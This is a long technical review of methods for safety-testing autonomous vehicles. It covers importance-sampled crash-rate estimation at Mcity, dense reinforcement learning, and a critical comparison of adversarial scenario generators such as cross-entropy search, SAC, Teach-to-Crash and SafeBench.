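The correction uses a statistical method called importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight. If another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary drives, but the test generator makes this happen in 1 of every 10, the manoeuvre is 1,000 times too common in the tests. Each resulting crash therefore counts as one thousandth of a crash.

About 100 of every 1,000 simulated drives will include this cut-in. If 30 of those end in a crash, they count as 0.001 crashes each, or 0.03 in total, which is a rate of 3 per 100,000 drives. Ordinary traffic would give the same rate, because 1 in 10,000 drives would include the cut-in and 30% of those would crash. Drives without the cut-in are slightly less common in the test than in ordinary traffic (9 in 10 instead of 9,999 in 10,000), so a crash in one of those counts as 1.11.

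The general formula, as given by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, is in essence

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,c_i, \qquad W_i = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ is the probability that the surrounding vehicles take action $u_k$ in situation $s_k$ in ordinary traffic, and $q$ is the probability that they take it in the test. The ratios multiply, so a crash that required two such cut-ins, each 1,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, would count as one millionth of a crash.

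In the example, the direct method needs about 1.4 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the weighted test needs about 1,400.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every manoeuvre that can cause a crash in ordinary traffic remains possible in the test. If the generator never produces a car that runs a red light, the test omits the crashes such cars would have caused. Weighting the crashes that do occur cannot correct for this, so the estimate will be too low however long the test runs.

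A less obvious problem arises if the generator leaves a manoeuvre possible but fails to make it more common. Suppose the cut-in stays at 1 in 10,000, and 100 testers each run 1,000 drives. About 97 of them will see no crash from it, so their estimates will leave it out. The other three will see one, count it at full weight and report a rate more than 30 times too high. The average over all 100 testers is correct, but a real tester has only one result. The 97 can't detect the problem from their margin of error, because they calculate it from the crashes they saw.

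Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed a failure of this kind in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They tested an IDM-controlled car as it overtook two others. To decide which actions to make more common, their generator used a stand-in for the car, a driver model more cautious than the IDM. The stand-in could avoid crashes that the IDM would have had, so the generator probably left out some situations that mattered. The estimate did not converge to the crash rate they had measured in ordinary simulated traffic. When they combined three stand-ins with different driving styles, the estimates were correct for all three cars tested.

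### Choosing the vehicle and the moment

Changing the behaviour of every vehicle at every moment would also make the estimate unreliable, because each change makes the weights more uneven and the effects compound. If every altered decision raises the average squared weight by 1%, then 1,000 altered decisions multiply it by about 21,000, and a few drives with very large weights dominate the result.

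In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the predecessor of the *Nature* paper, the generator therefore alters only a few decisions. All other vehicles keep their natural behaviour, for which $P/q$ is 1. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

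To find the decisions worth altering, the program scores every action of every nearby vehicle:

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s, u)$$

Say the car in the next lane has a 1-in-10,000 chance of cutting in, which would cause a crash 30% of the time. The car ahead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash 1% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives the cut-in a score of 0.00003 and the braking a score of 0.00001. The program adds up the scores of each vehicle's actions and picks the vehicle with the highest total, here the one in the next lane. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive naturally.

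The chosen vehicle doesn't attack every time. It follows a mixture of its natural behaviour and the dangerous actions, with the higher-scoring actions more likely. If the dangerous actions get 10% of the probability and the cut-in is the only one, it happens about 1 time in 10, as in the earlier example. The natural part of the mixture matters because it keeps manoeuvres possible that the scores have missed. (The formula that Liu and colleagues print for the mixture leaves out the natural part and multiplies the rest by 3,000, which cannot give a probability, so their program presumably does something else.)

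The program scores each action by its estimated probability of leading to a crash. It has to make these estimates using a stand-in for the vehicle under test, so the choice of stand-in matters a great deal. In theory, if the exact probabilities were available, the program could make every drive end in a crash with the same weight. One drive would then be enough to find the crash rate, but the rate would already be known from those probabilities.

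### Learning from critical moments only

Whether a cut-in leads to a crash depends on what both cars do over the next few seconds. Reinforcement learning can account for this, but it struggles when almost every moment is uneventful. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

A neural network learns by averaging corrections computed from many recorded moments. Corrections from uneventful moments point in arbitrary directions, so they cancel out in the long run but not in any particular batch. If a batch has a million uneventful moments and one critical moment, and each produces a correction of about one unit, the random corrections typically add up to about 1,000 units. The correction from the critical moment points in the right direction but has hardly any effect.

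Liu and Feng prove that leaving out the uneventful moments does not change the expected correction and never increases its variance. The proof assumes that corrections from uneventful moments average exactly zero. If one moment in a million is critical, and corrections from critical moments are about as large as the others, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. Liu and Feng consider this similarity in size realistic mainly at the start of training, while the network's settings are still random.

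Dense reinforcement learning applies this idea by deleting the uncritical states from the recorded drives and joining the critical ones together, as if each had directly followed the one before. For example, if a drive ends in a crash at step 120 and only steps 61 to 63 and 118 to 120 are critical, the edited drive has six steps. Credit for the crash then passes directly from step 118 to step 63, skipping 54 steps in which the generator had nothing to decide.

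If the deleted states really are uncritical, the generator needs nothing from them, because the surrounding vehicles drive naturally in those states whatever the generator has learned. Liu and Feng point out that the network must see near misses as well as crashes, since it cannot learn what makes the difference between the two from crashes alone.

### From a simulated motorway to a real car

Feng and colleagues ran their 2021 experiments on a simulated motorway. They used recordings of everyday driving collected by the University of Michigan, keeping only motorway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight. For each kind of situation, they counted how often drivers took each of 33 actions, which were 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. Each simulated vehicle picks an action at random once a second, according to these frequencies.

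They tested two simulated drivers, one based on a driving model and one trained by reinforcement learning. The altered traffic gave the same accident rates as ordinary simulated traffic but required several orders of magnitude less testing.

Over about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the traffic model closely reproduced the recorded speeds and gaps. At the Michigan crash rate, human drivers would average only about 0.04 crashes over that distance, so the match is weak evidence that the model reproduces rare, dangerous behaviour accurately. The vehicles also choose their actions independently of one another and complete each lane change within a second, which probably gives other drivers less time to react than on a real road.

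After running simulations for the *Nature* paper, the researchers tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source ADS, on a motorway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town in Ann Arbor. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator linked to the track. The car braked and steered in response to this virtual traffic, so the test included the behaviour of real brakes and tyres without risking a real collision.

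Feng, Sun and colleagues report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster with their trained traffic than with ordinary traffic. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as 99.99% of test miles, a factor of 10,000, although the factor in its headline is 1,000.

The speed-up can also be much smaller. In the overtaking experiment by Yang and colleagues, combining the three stand-ins equally reduced the number of tests by a factor of 27 to 36, depending on the car. For the IDM car, the number fell from 123 million to about 4.5 million. Adjusting the combination for each car raised the factor to between 43 and 46.

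### A crash rate for Autoware

Liu, Feng and others from the *Nature* paper later estimated a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software. They used a simulated copy of Mcity with three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The simulated drivers now make human errors. At each step, every driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while.

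Liu and colleagues adjusted these chances until the mix of crash types was close to the mix in real crash statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Because the model had been fitted to crash statistics, this agreement is not independent evidence that the model is realistic.

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 test drives, each at most one lap of the route. From these, they estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions.

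The comparison with human drivers may overstate Autoware's crash rate relative to theirs, because official statistics usually leave out minor, unreported bumps, whereas the simulation also counts impacts at less than 5 miles per hour. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports for highly automated vehicles and judged that only 22% of the crashes would or might have been reported to the police. If the same share applied to Autoware's simulated crashes, its rate of such crashes would still be more than 200 times the human rate.

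The estimate may also be too low. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, bypassing its perception software, so the rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect an object. They also used a model of human driving as the stand-in for Autoware. Autoware evidently drives much worse than that model, so the generator may have missed situations that are dangerous only for Autoware, as happened with the cautious stand-in in the overtaking experiment.

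All four reported crash types are collisions between vehicles. In a separate test with predefined scenarios, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. If the simulated traffic contained no pedestrians, the crash rate excludes pedestrian collisions, which may be Autoware's worst weakness.

Such a high crash rate also makes this an easy case. At one crash every 330 miles, about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have been enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. Weighting saves the most simulated driving when crashes are rare, so a much better test of the method would use a system that drives about as safely as a person.

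The crash rate includes every crash, whoever caused it. In a track test with a real car, a virtual vehicle ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. Unavoidable crashes are less of a problem here than in a search for faults, because the weights reduce them to their natural frequency and human drivers would have them too.

The same drives also revealed faults in Autoware. It got stuck in a roundabout after changing its path to avoid an entering car, and its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another drive, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

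### Dependence on the traffic model

Any error in the natural probabilities carries over into the estimated crash rate. If real drivers make a dangerous cut-in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate gives crashes caused by that cut-in half the weight it should. More simulations make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

Neither the 2021 study nor the 2026 study varied the weather or the light. The 2021 traffic model comes from dry roads in daylight, and the 2026 test was limited to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The resulting crash rates may not hold in heavy rain or at night. The generator in the *Nature* paper also controls only the surrounding vehicles.

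Importance weighting could also correct for weather. If 1% of real driving is in fog and the test uses fog in half its drives, a crash in fog should count as 0.02 of a crash. DeepCollision and AVASTRA changed the weather freely and had no such correction. To apply one, testers would also need to know how other drivers behave in fog, and data on dangerous behaviour are even scarcer for fog than for driving in general.

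### Use in safety assessments

The University of Michigan uses the method as half of a safety assessment at Mcity. The other half is a set of fixed scenarios, similar to a driving test for people. The first version of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) called this half the Driver Licensing Test, and the 2026 version calls it the Behavioral Competency Test. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills tested.

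Companies seem to have used the fixed scenarios more than the crash-rate estimate. In November 2023, researchers began testing a May Mobility vehicle identical to those planned for a shuttle service in Detroit and intended to use both methods, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). But an opinion piece from Mcity in The Hill mentions commercial systems only in connection with the licensing test, and open-source software in connection with the full assessment. In the 2026 track tests, a Tesla passed all ten fixed scenarios it was given, but Liu and colleagues did not estimate its crash rate.

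In 2024, Liu called for a driving test for self-driving cars and suggested that it could be compulsory or voluntary. At the time, the US government investigated such vehicles only after serious incidents, according to Fortune (2024).

Waymo's fleet has driven far enough for researchers to calculate its crash rate directly. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. A direct count needs no model of human driving, but it is possible only after the cars have driven millions of miles among the public.

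## Reinforcement learning against cross-entropy, evolutionary and language-model search

Falsification means finding any drive in which a system breaks a stated rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of three tasks in safety testing, alongside finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen. Estimating a crash rate requires a model of ordinary traffic, but falsification needs no probabilities, so many search methods can do it, and some are much simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

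*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search. The cars under test use adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead, and MOBIL, a rule for deciding when to change lanes. An attacking vehicle drives in front of them, either on a single-lane road, where the cars form a platoon, or on a multi-lane highway. The paper reports no changes of weather or light. It describes the scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which one program defines a range of scenarios. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, draws scenarios from that range and uses the results to guide further sampling (*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, 2021).

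### A crash written as a formula

The attacker succeeds if two of the cars behind it crash into each other and it stays out of the crash itself. Chang and colleagues share this definition with Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, who study how a malicious driver could exploit cruise control. In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, it reads

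$$\psi = F\,(\text{some } d_{i,i+1} \le d_{\text{safe}},\ i \ge 1)\ \wedge\ G\,(d_{0,1} > d_{\text{safe}})$$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "always". The attacker is vehicle 0, and the cars behind it are 1, 2 and so on. The distance between the centres of neighbouring vehicles $i$ and $i+1$ is $d_{i,i+1}$.

A search needs to know how close a failed attack came, and the formula alone gives only true or false. The robustness score, $\rho$, supplies a number by replacing "at some point" with a maximum over time, and "always" and "and" with a minimum:

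$$\rho = \min\left(\max_{t,\,i\ge 1}\,[d_{\text{safe}} - d_{i,i+1}(t)],\ \ \min_t\,[d_{0,1}(t) - d_{\text{safe}}]\right)$$

Suppose $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 5 metres. If two of the following cars come within 7 metres of each other and the attacker's own distance never falls below 9 metres, the score is the lower of −2 and 4, so the attack falls 2 metres short. If the two cars come within 4.5 metres, the score is 0.5 and the attack succeeds. If the first follower also comes within 4 metres of the attacker, the score drops to −1, however close the cars further back come to each other.

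That second condition excludes many crashes. One experiment in *D4+* set the cars to keep a gap of only 2 metres, and the attacker was hit in all 100 drives. Most successful attacks with fixed braking patterns came at gaps of 5 to 7 metres and a target speed of 20 metres per second. At that speed, a gap of 6 metres is a headway of 0.3 seconds, compared with the two seconds that the networks in the study by Kuutti and colleagues tried to keep. Such crashes may be due more to the gap setting than to the controller. Chang and colleagues do not report the gap their cars kept.

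### Cross-entropy search and soft actor-critic

The cross-entropy method chooses a whole attack before the drive starts. It draws a batch of attacks from a probability distribution, simulates them, keeps the best-scoring ones and fits the distribution to them before drawing again. Suppose the only choice is when to brake, and the first 100 brake times come from a bell curve centred on 10 seconds. If the ten best are around 13 seconds, the next curve is narrower and centred on 13. Corso and colleagues note that testers often keep between 1% and 20% of each batch, which lets the search make progress even before it has found a failure. The method was developed for importance sampling, the technique behind the crash-rate estimates at Mcity.

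In this comparison, cross-entropy search also had a template, a fixed pattern of driving with a few numbers for the search to choose. One template in *D4+* has two periods of braking or acceleration, so the search chooses only six numbers: four times and two strengths.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement-learning method, chooses acceleration and steering at every step. Like DDPG, it has one network for the controls (the actor) and one for estimating future reward (the critic), but its actor outputs a probability distribution. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the choice of action random:

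$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is higher when the actor spreads its choices more widely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is meant to stop the learner from settling too early on one manoeuvre. The learner's state is a set of 346 numbers from simulated lidar scanners.

The reward gives the learner little guidance. At the end of a drive, it has one value for success and another for failure, depending only on whether the robustness score is positive. At every other step, it depends on the attacker's own speed and forward progress, so an attack that narrowly fails earns no more than one that fails completely. The reward may even discourage useful moves, because the attacks that emerged in *D4+* relied on hard braking. In a typical attack, the attacker braked fully, accelerated fully after about six seconds so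 that the cars behind sped up, and braked fully again six seconds later.

### More crashes per drive, fewer per hour

The table gives averages over four repetitions. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Road | Method | Failures per 1,000 drives | Time per drive | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 s | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | SAC | 104 | 7.3 s | 51 |
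| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 s | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | SAC | 155 | 7.2 s | 77 |

Cross-entropy search found five times as many failures per drive in the platoon, and ten times as many per hour. On the highway, SAC found 31% more failures per drive, and the standard deviations were only 6 and 8 failures, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But each SAC drive took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy search found two and a half times as many failures per hour. SAC would match that rate only if its drives took less than 2.9 seconds.

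Chang and colleagues do not explain the difference in time. Simulating lidar and running a neural network at every step probably both contribute, and faster code might narrow the gap. They had already modified their interface to keep the simulator running between drives, which raised steps per second by 83% on a small map but only 6% on a large one.

The hourly figures also leave out training. Cross-entropy search learns as it samples, but the 1,000 SAC drives seem to come from an already trained policy, and Chang and colleagues do not report how many drives the training took. For every 1,000 training drives, cross-entropy search could have found about 118 failures on the highway. SAC's lead after training is 37 failures per 1,000 drives, so it would need about 3,200 more drives to make up those 118, ignoring any failures it found during training.

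Chang and colleagues attribute the platoon result partly to that narrow scenario and to the template, which already contains the kind of driving that works. Testing free control in place of the template would have shown how much the template helped. The study also lacks a random baseline, even though MORLOT's apparent success had already disappeared when compared with a corrected random baseline.

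Cross-entropy search may not be the strongest method to compare reinforcement learning against. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared it with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next attack. They tested both on four cars in CARLA, with 100 drives for each setting. With free control over the throttle and brakes, Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 crashes from a standing start and cross-entropy search found 369. At a steady speed, the figures were 1,840 and 869. The results were much closer with templates, where Bayesian optimisation found 246 crashes to cross-entropy search's 185 with one template and 178 to 169 with the other. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that 100 drives are too few for cross-entropy search when it has many numbers to choose.

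### Variety, severity and realism

Chang and colleagues also scored the failures themselves:

| Score | Platoon: cross-entropy | Platoon: SAC | Highway: cross-entropy | Highway: SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Risk (higher is better) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Difference from ordinary driving (lower is better) | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

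The first two scores, dispersion and discrepancy, measure coverage. Each failure is a point in a space whose dimensions include which cars crashed, how hard the attacker accelerated and, in the platoon, how long the crash took. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no failures. Discrepancy measures how unevenly the failures are spread. If a region makes up a quarter of the space but contains 60% of the failures, the discrepancy is at least 0.35.

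In the platoon, SAC's failures covered the space slightly better on both dispersion and discrepancy. This is more impressive than it looks, because cross-entropy search found five times as many failures, and extra points can only shrink the largest gap. On the highway, SAC's small lead in dispersion may simply come from its larger number of failures. Its discrepancy there was clearly worse, so its crashes were more concentrated.

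The risk score combines severity with variety. It depends on how close the crashing cars were, how hard they braked and how fast they were going. On the highway, SAC's score was 73% higher than cross-entropy search's, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. This is the study's best evidence for using reinforcement learning, at least for a tester who would accept fewer crashes if they were more serious. In the platoon, cross-entropy search had the higher risk score.

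Chang and colleagues also conclude that SAC's failures are more realistic, but their results give this claim little support. They measure realism by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the attacker drives just like an ordinary driver and grows as the two differ. SAC did better on both roads, but the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. On the highway, its average was 0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.171. A true divergence cannot be negative, and four non-negative numbers with so low an average could not vary that much. Some of the estimates must therefore have been negative, unless the standard deviation describes something other than the four runs.

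### Teach-to-Crash: one language model redirects another

*Teach-to-Crash* uses two language models in place of a learned policy. The Student, gpt-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario specifies where two traffic vehicles should be and how fast they should drive over six ten-second periods. The positions are cells in a grid around the car under test, such as "ahead" or "front left". A checking program discards malformed scenarios, and CARLA runs the rest.

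When progress stalls, the Teacher, gpt-5-mini, reads the results of the last ten drives and writes one line of advice for the next batch, such as having one vehicle cut in while the other blocks the way out. Progress counts as stalled if the collision rate is below 90% and has not risen, or if the average time to a collision is above 12 seconds and has not fallen.

The main experiments tested CARLA's built-in autopilot on one highway map, Town06, in sunny daytime weather. The car's target speed was 60 miles per hour in one set-up and about 48 in the other. There were two baselines, neither of which uses reinforcement learning. *PAFOT* (2024) searches the same kind of grid with a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene uses a language model to turn written descriptions into Scenic programs, without feedback from the drives. Each method had ten runs, and Teach-to-Crash executed about 450 drives in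 each:

| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a collision, 60 mph | 91.1% | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Drives with a collision, 48 mph | 90.5% | 80.5% | 75.7% |
| Average time to first collision, 60 mph | 17.4 s | 22.4 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour, 60 mph | 128 | 162 | 42 |

The hourly collision rates in the last row do not all match the rates implied by the first three rows. A drive ends at the collision or after 60 seconds. With PAFOT, 77.7% of drives end in a collision after 22.4 seconds on average and the rest last 60, so an average drive takes 30.8 seconds and an hour should contain about 91 collisions, not the published 162. The same calculation gives 42 for ChatScene, exactly as published, and 155 for Teach-to-Crash. Teach-to-Crash's developers suggest that a few PAFOT runs produced bursts of almost instant crashes, but these would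 also have lowered PAFOT's average time to collision. Teach-to-Crash finds about 70% more collisions per simulated hour than PAFOT if the first three rows are right, but about 20% fewer if the published hourly rates are right. Neither comparison includes the time the language models take to respond.

There is also little evidence that the Teacher helps. At 60 miles per hour, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of all scenarios and 77% of all collisions. They caused a collision 90.8% of the time, slightly less often than the Student's unaided scenarios, at 92.6%. This comparison is slightly biased against the Teacher, which intervenes when the search is going badly. Runs without the Teacher would have shown whether it helps. Randomly chosen positions and speeds would have been another useful baseline, since every cell of the grid is close to the car and even random choices might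 cause many crashes.

Teach-to-Crash also reports the most varied failures, with about 405 distinct ones per run at the higher speed, compared with 236 for PAFOT. It had only about 409 collisions per run, so almost all of them counted as distinct. The measure compares the instructions given to the traffic vehicles, so a small change in one instruction counts as a new failure even if the crash looks the same.

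Its advantage over ChatScene in avoidable collisions depended on speed. At 60 miles per hour, its share of avoidable collisions was 39.8%, compared with 23.6% for ChatScene. At 48 miles per hour, the shares were almost equal, at 80.3% and 78.7%.

### From near-conflicts to collisions

A genetic algorithm that rewards closeness to a crash can get stuck on one kind of crash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*From Conflicts to Collisions*, 2026) saw this in AV-Fuzzer, an earlier generator that kept breeding from the same few near misses. They therefore first search for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near misses, and one scenario can contain many of them.

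In the first stage, a genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. If a traffic vehicle reaches a shared place up to 15 seconds before or after the car under test, the program slows it down or speeds it up by 1 metre per second for the whole approach, to bring the two arrivals closer together. In the second stage, the program takes the scenario with the most conflicts and changes the traffic vehicle's speed just before one of them, for instance by making it brake hard in the last second. It scores the result by

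$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of conflicts and $\Delta t_i$ is the time between the two arrivals in seconds. Two conflicts with gaps of 1 and 2.5 seconds score $1.25 + 2 = 3.25$. The program runs five rounds of each stage in turn, and starts afresh when its scenarios become too similar.

Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, on the longest straight road in the San Francisco map and then on the whole map. They do not describe any variation in weather. Each run had 1,600 drives, and they counted only collisions that they attributed to Apollo. The figures are averages, over three runs in the case of their own method:

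| Road | Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Drives until the first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| Straight road | AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| Straight road | MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Whole map | Two-stage search | 178 | 13 | 20 |
| Whole map | Legend | 110 | 11 | 11 |

MOSAT is a genetic algorithm that changes whole groups of manoeuvres at once, and Legend uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenarios for a search. None of the three baselines uses reinforcement learning. Including one that does would have been feasible, since *From Particles to Perils* (2026) uses both MOSAT and GARL, which has a reinforcement-learning component, as baselines in its tests of Apollo and Autoware.

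The new method improves on AV-Fuzzer almost entirely in the variety of collisions it finds. On the straight road, it found twice as many types but about the same total number. Chen and colleagues classified the collisions by watching how the vehicles moved, so the type counts depend on their judgement, and a lead of two types over MOSAT or Legend is not very secure.

Their tests of the method's parts are more convincing. Without the first stage, the number of collisions on the straight road fell from 310 to 197 and the number of types from 11 to 7. When random changes also replaced the targeted ones, only 123 collisions of 4 types remained. Three types came from a single scenario in which a car changed lanes and crossed Apollo's path at several points. The program altered the car's speed before different conflicts, and each change led to a different crash.

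### When choosing step by step should help

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the drive. An attacker that picks one of five actions every second has about 10 million possible plans for a 10-second drive and 95 trillion for a 20-second drive. Corso and colleagues explain that a learned policy can be easier to optimise over long drives because it only has to represent a response to each situation, not the whole plan. It can also react to events during the drive. But it often needs many drives to train, its training can be unstable, and the simulator usually has to report its state after every step.

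Step-by-step learning should therefore do better when drives involve many decisions and the right move depends on what the car under test has just done, and worse when a few well-chosen numbers can describe a crash. The results of Chang and colleagues fit this prediction when counted by failures per drive, since SAC lost in the platoon and won on the highway, where the cars could change lanes. But two roads are a small sample, and cross-entropy search did better per hour on both.

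An older experiment supports reinforcement learning more strongly. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried to make a simulated car with an automatic transmission break nine rules by controlling its throttle and brakes. They compared two reinforcement-learning methods with two methods that search over whole plans, cross-entropy search and simulated annealing. Each method had 20 attempts at each rule, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. The 200 included simulations used for training, which makes the comparison fairer than one that leaves out training. Reinforcement learning needed significantly fewer simulations for five rules, and cross-entropy search for one.

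The largest gap came on the simplest rule, that the car must never exceed a certain speed. A double DQN broke it in all 20 attempts, while the two whole-plan methods never did. Breaking a speed limit probably requires little more than holding the throttle open, which a fixed plan could also do. Akazaki and colleagues noticed that their double DQN tended to choose extreme values, which would help here. The same tendency hurt it on a rule about staying in first gear after a shift, which it broke in 10% of attempts, compared with 85% for cross-entropy search. Its success on the speed rule may therefore owe more to its preference for extreme values than to its ability to react.

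*Dynasto* supports the same conclusion, since replaying a DQN's successful action sequences from varied starting positions found more valid collisions than the DQN did alone. A plan made in advance can also respond to the car under test if its instructions are defined relative to that car. In PAFOT and Teach-to-Crash, an instruction such as "move to the front left" refers to the car's current position, so the traffic vehicle follows the car even if the car brakes unexpectedly. A learned policy would have to beat such plans on the same roads, with its training time counted, to show that learning when to react is worthwhile.

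## Shared benchmarks and simulators that do not repeat themselves

Most studies of collision search use their own roads, driving system and scoring rules, so their collision rates are hard to compare. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common test bench in CARLA to address this. Its eight scenario types come from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations and include an obstacle on a straight road, a car running a red light and an unprotected left turn. Each type has ten routes, which differ in the number of lanes, the junction layout and the road signs.

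Xu and colleagues built four scenario generators into SafeBench. Learning to Collide uses reinforcement learning to choose where another road user starts. AdvSim uses Bayesian optimisation to change the paths of surrounding vehicles. Carla Scenario Generator runs a grid search over the settings of rule-based scenarios, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for dangerous paths that still obey constraints.

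The four drivers under test were each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm: DDPG, SAC, TD3 or PPO. Each driver's overall score is a weighted sum of ten measures, including collisions, red lights, stop signs, driving off the road, route completion and harsh acceleration. A scenario generator does well if it makes that score low.

### Learning to Collide: one decision per drive

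Most of the learned generators in earlier sections act repeatedly during a drive. In *Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the learner acts only once, before the drive begins. It places a cyclist near a junction by choosing four numbers: the cyclist's two position coordinates, the direction the cyclist faces, and how close the car must come before the cyclist sets off.

The learner draws the numbers in order, so the cyclist's direction can depend on the position, and the trigger distance on both. For each number, a neural network takes the car's route and target speed and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The reward is

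$$R = -d + 10\,c - 20\,n$$

where $d$ is the distance between cyclist and car, $c$ is 1 if they collide, and $n$ is 1 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the car's route. The last term discourages the learner from simply putting the cyclist in the way.

The network learns by REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. Unlike Q-learning, a policy gradient method changes the policy itself, in the direction

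$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(a_i)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_i)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\pi_\phi(a_i)$ is the probability density of the choice $a_i$. Training makes choices with high rewards more likely and choices with negative rewards less likely.

Suppose the trigger distance $a$ is drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu = 20$ metres and standard deviation $\sigma = 5$ metres. The gradient of the log-density with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A draw of 25 metres ends in a collision and gets a reward of 9, while a draw of 15 metres misses and gets −6. Their contributions to the gradient are $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ and $-6 \times -0.2 = 1.2$, which average 1.5. Both are positive, so they move the mean up towards the distance that led to a collision.

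The method handles continuous numbers, which a DQN cannot. It also avoids the discounting problem the DQN had on MORLOT's left turn, because each drive has one decision and one reward. However, once the cyclist sets off, it cannot respond to the car.

Ding and colleagues trained the generator on ten routes with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h, using at most 1,600 drives, and then tested it on four other routes. The generator placed the cyclist to the left of the junction for left turns and to the right for right turns, in spots that drivers tend to overlook. In 30 experiments per method, the generator caused collisions slightly more often than a version that chose the four numbers independently. Random sampling had a low collision rate, and hand-designed settings from a CARLA driving competition worked only under some conditions. The grid search had 2,400 combinations to try and had to start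 again for every new route or speed.

The car under test used a simple path-following controller. It probably didn't brake for obstacles, in which case the learner only had to get the timing right. The bell curves also have a single peak, so each trained generator finds one dangerous region even when both sides of the road contain one, and six training runs produced six different solutions.

### How the generators ranked

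In SafeBench, generators that needed a driver to train against used a stand-in trained with SAC. The four generators produced 3,140 scenarios in total. Xu and colleagues tested all four drivers on every scenario and kept the 2,352 in which at least two drivers crashed.

| Generator | Collision rate before selection | Share of scenarios kept | Collision rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
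| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| AdvSim | 62.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Learning to Collide | 48.9% | 60.1% | 78.9% |

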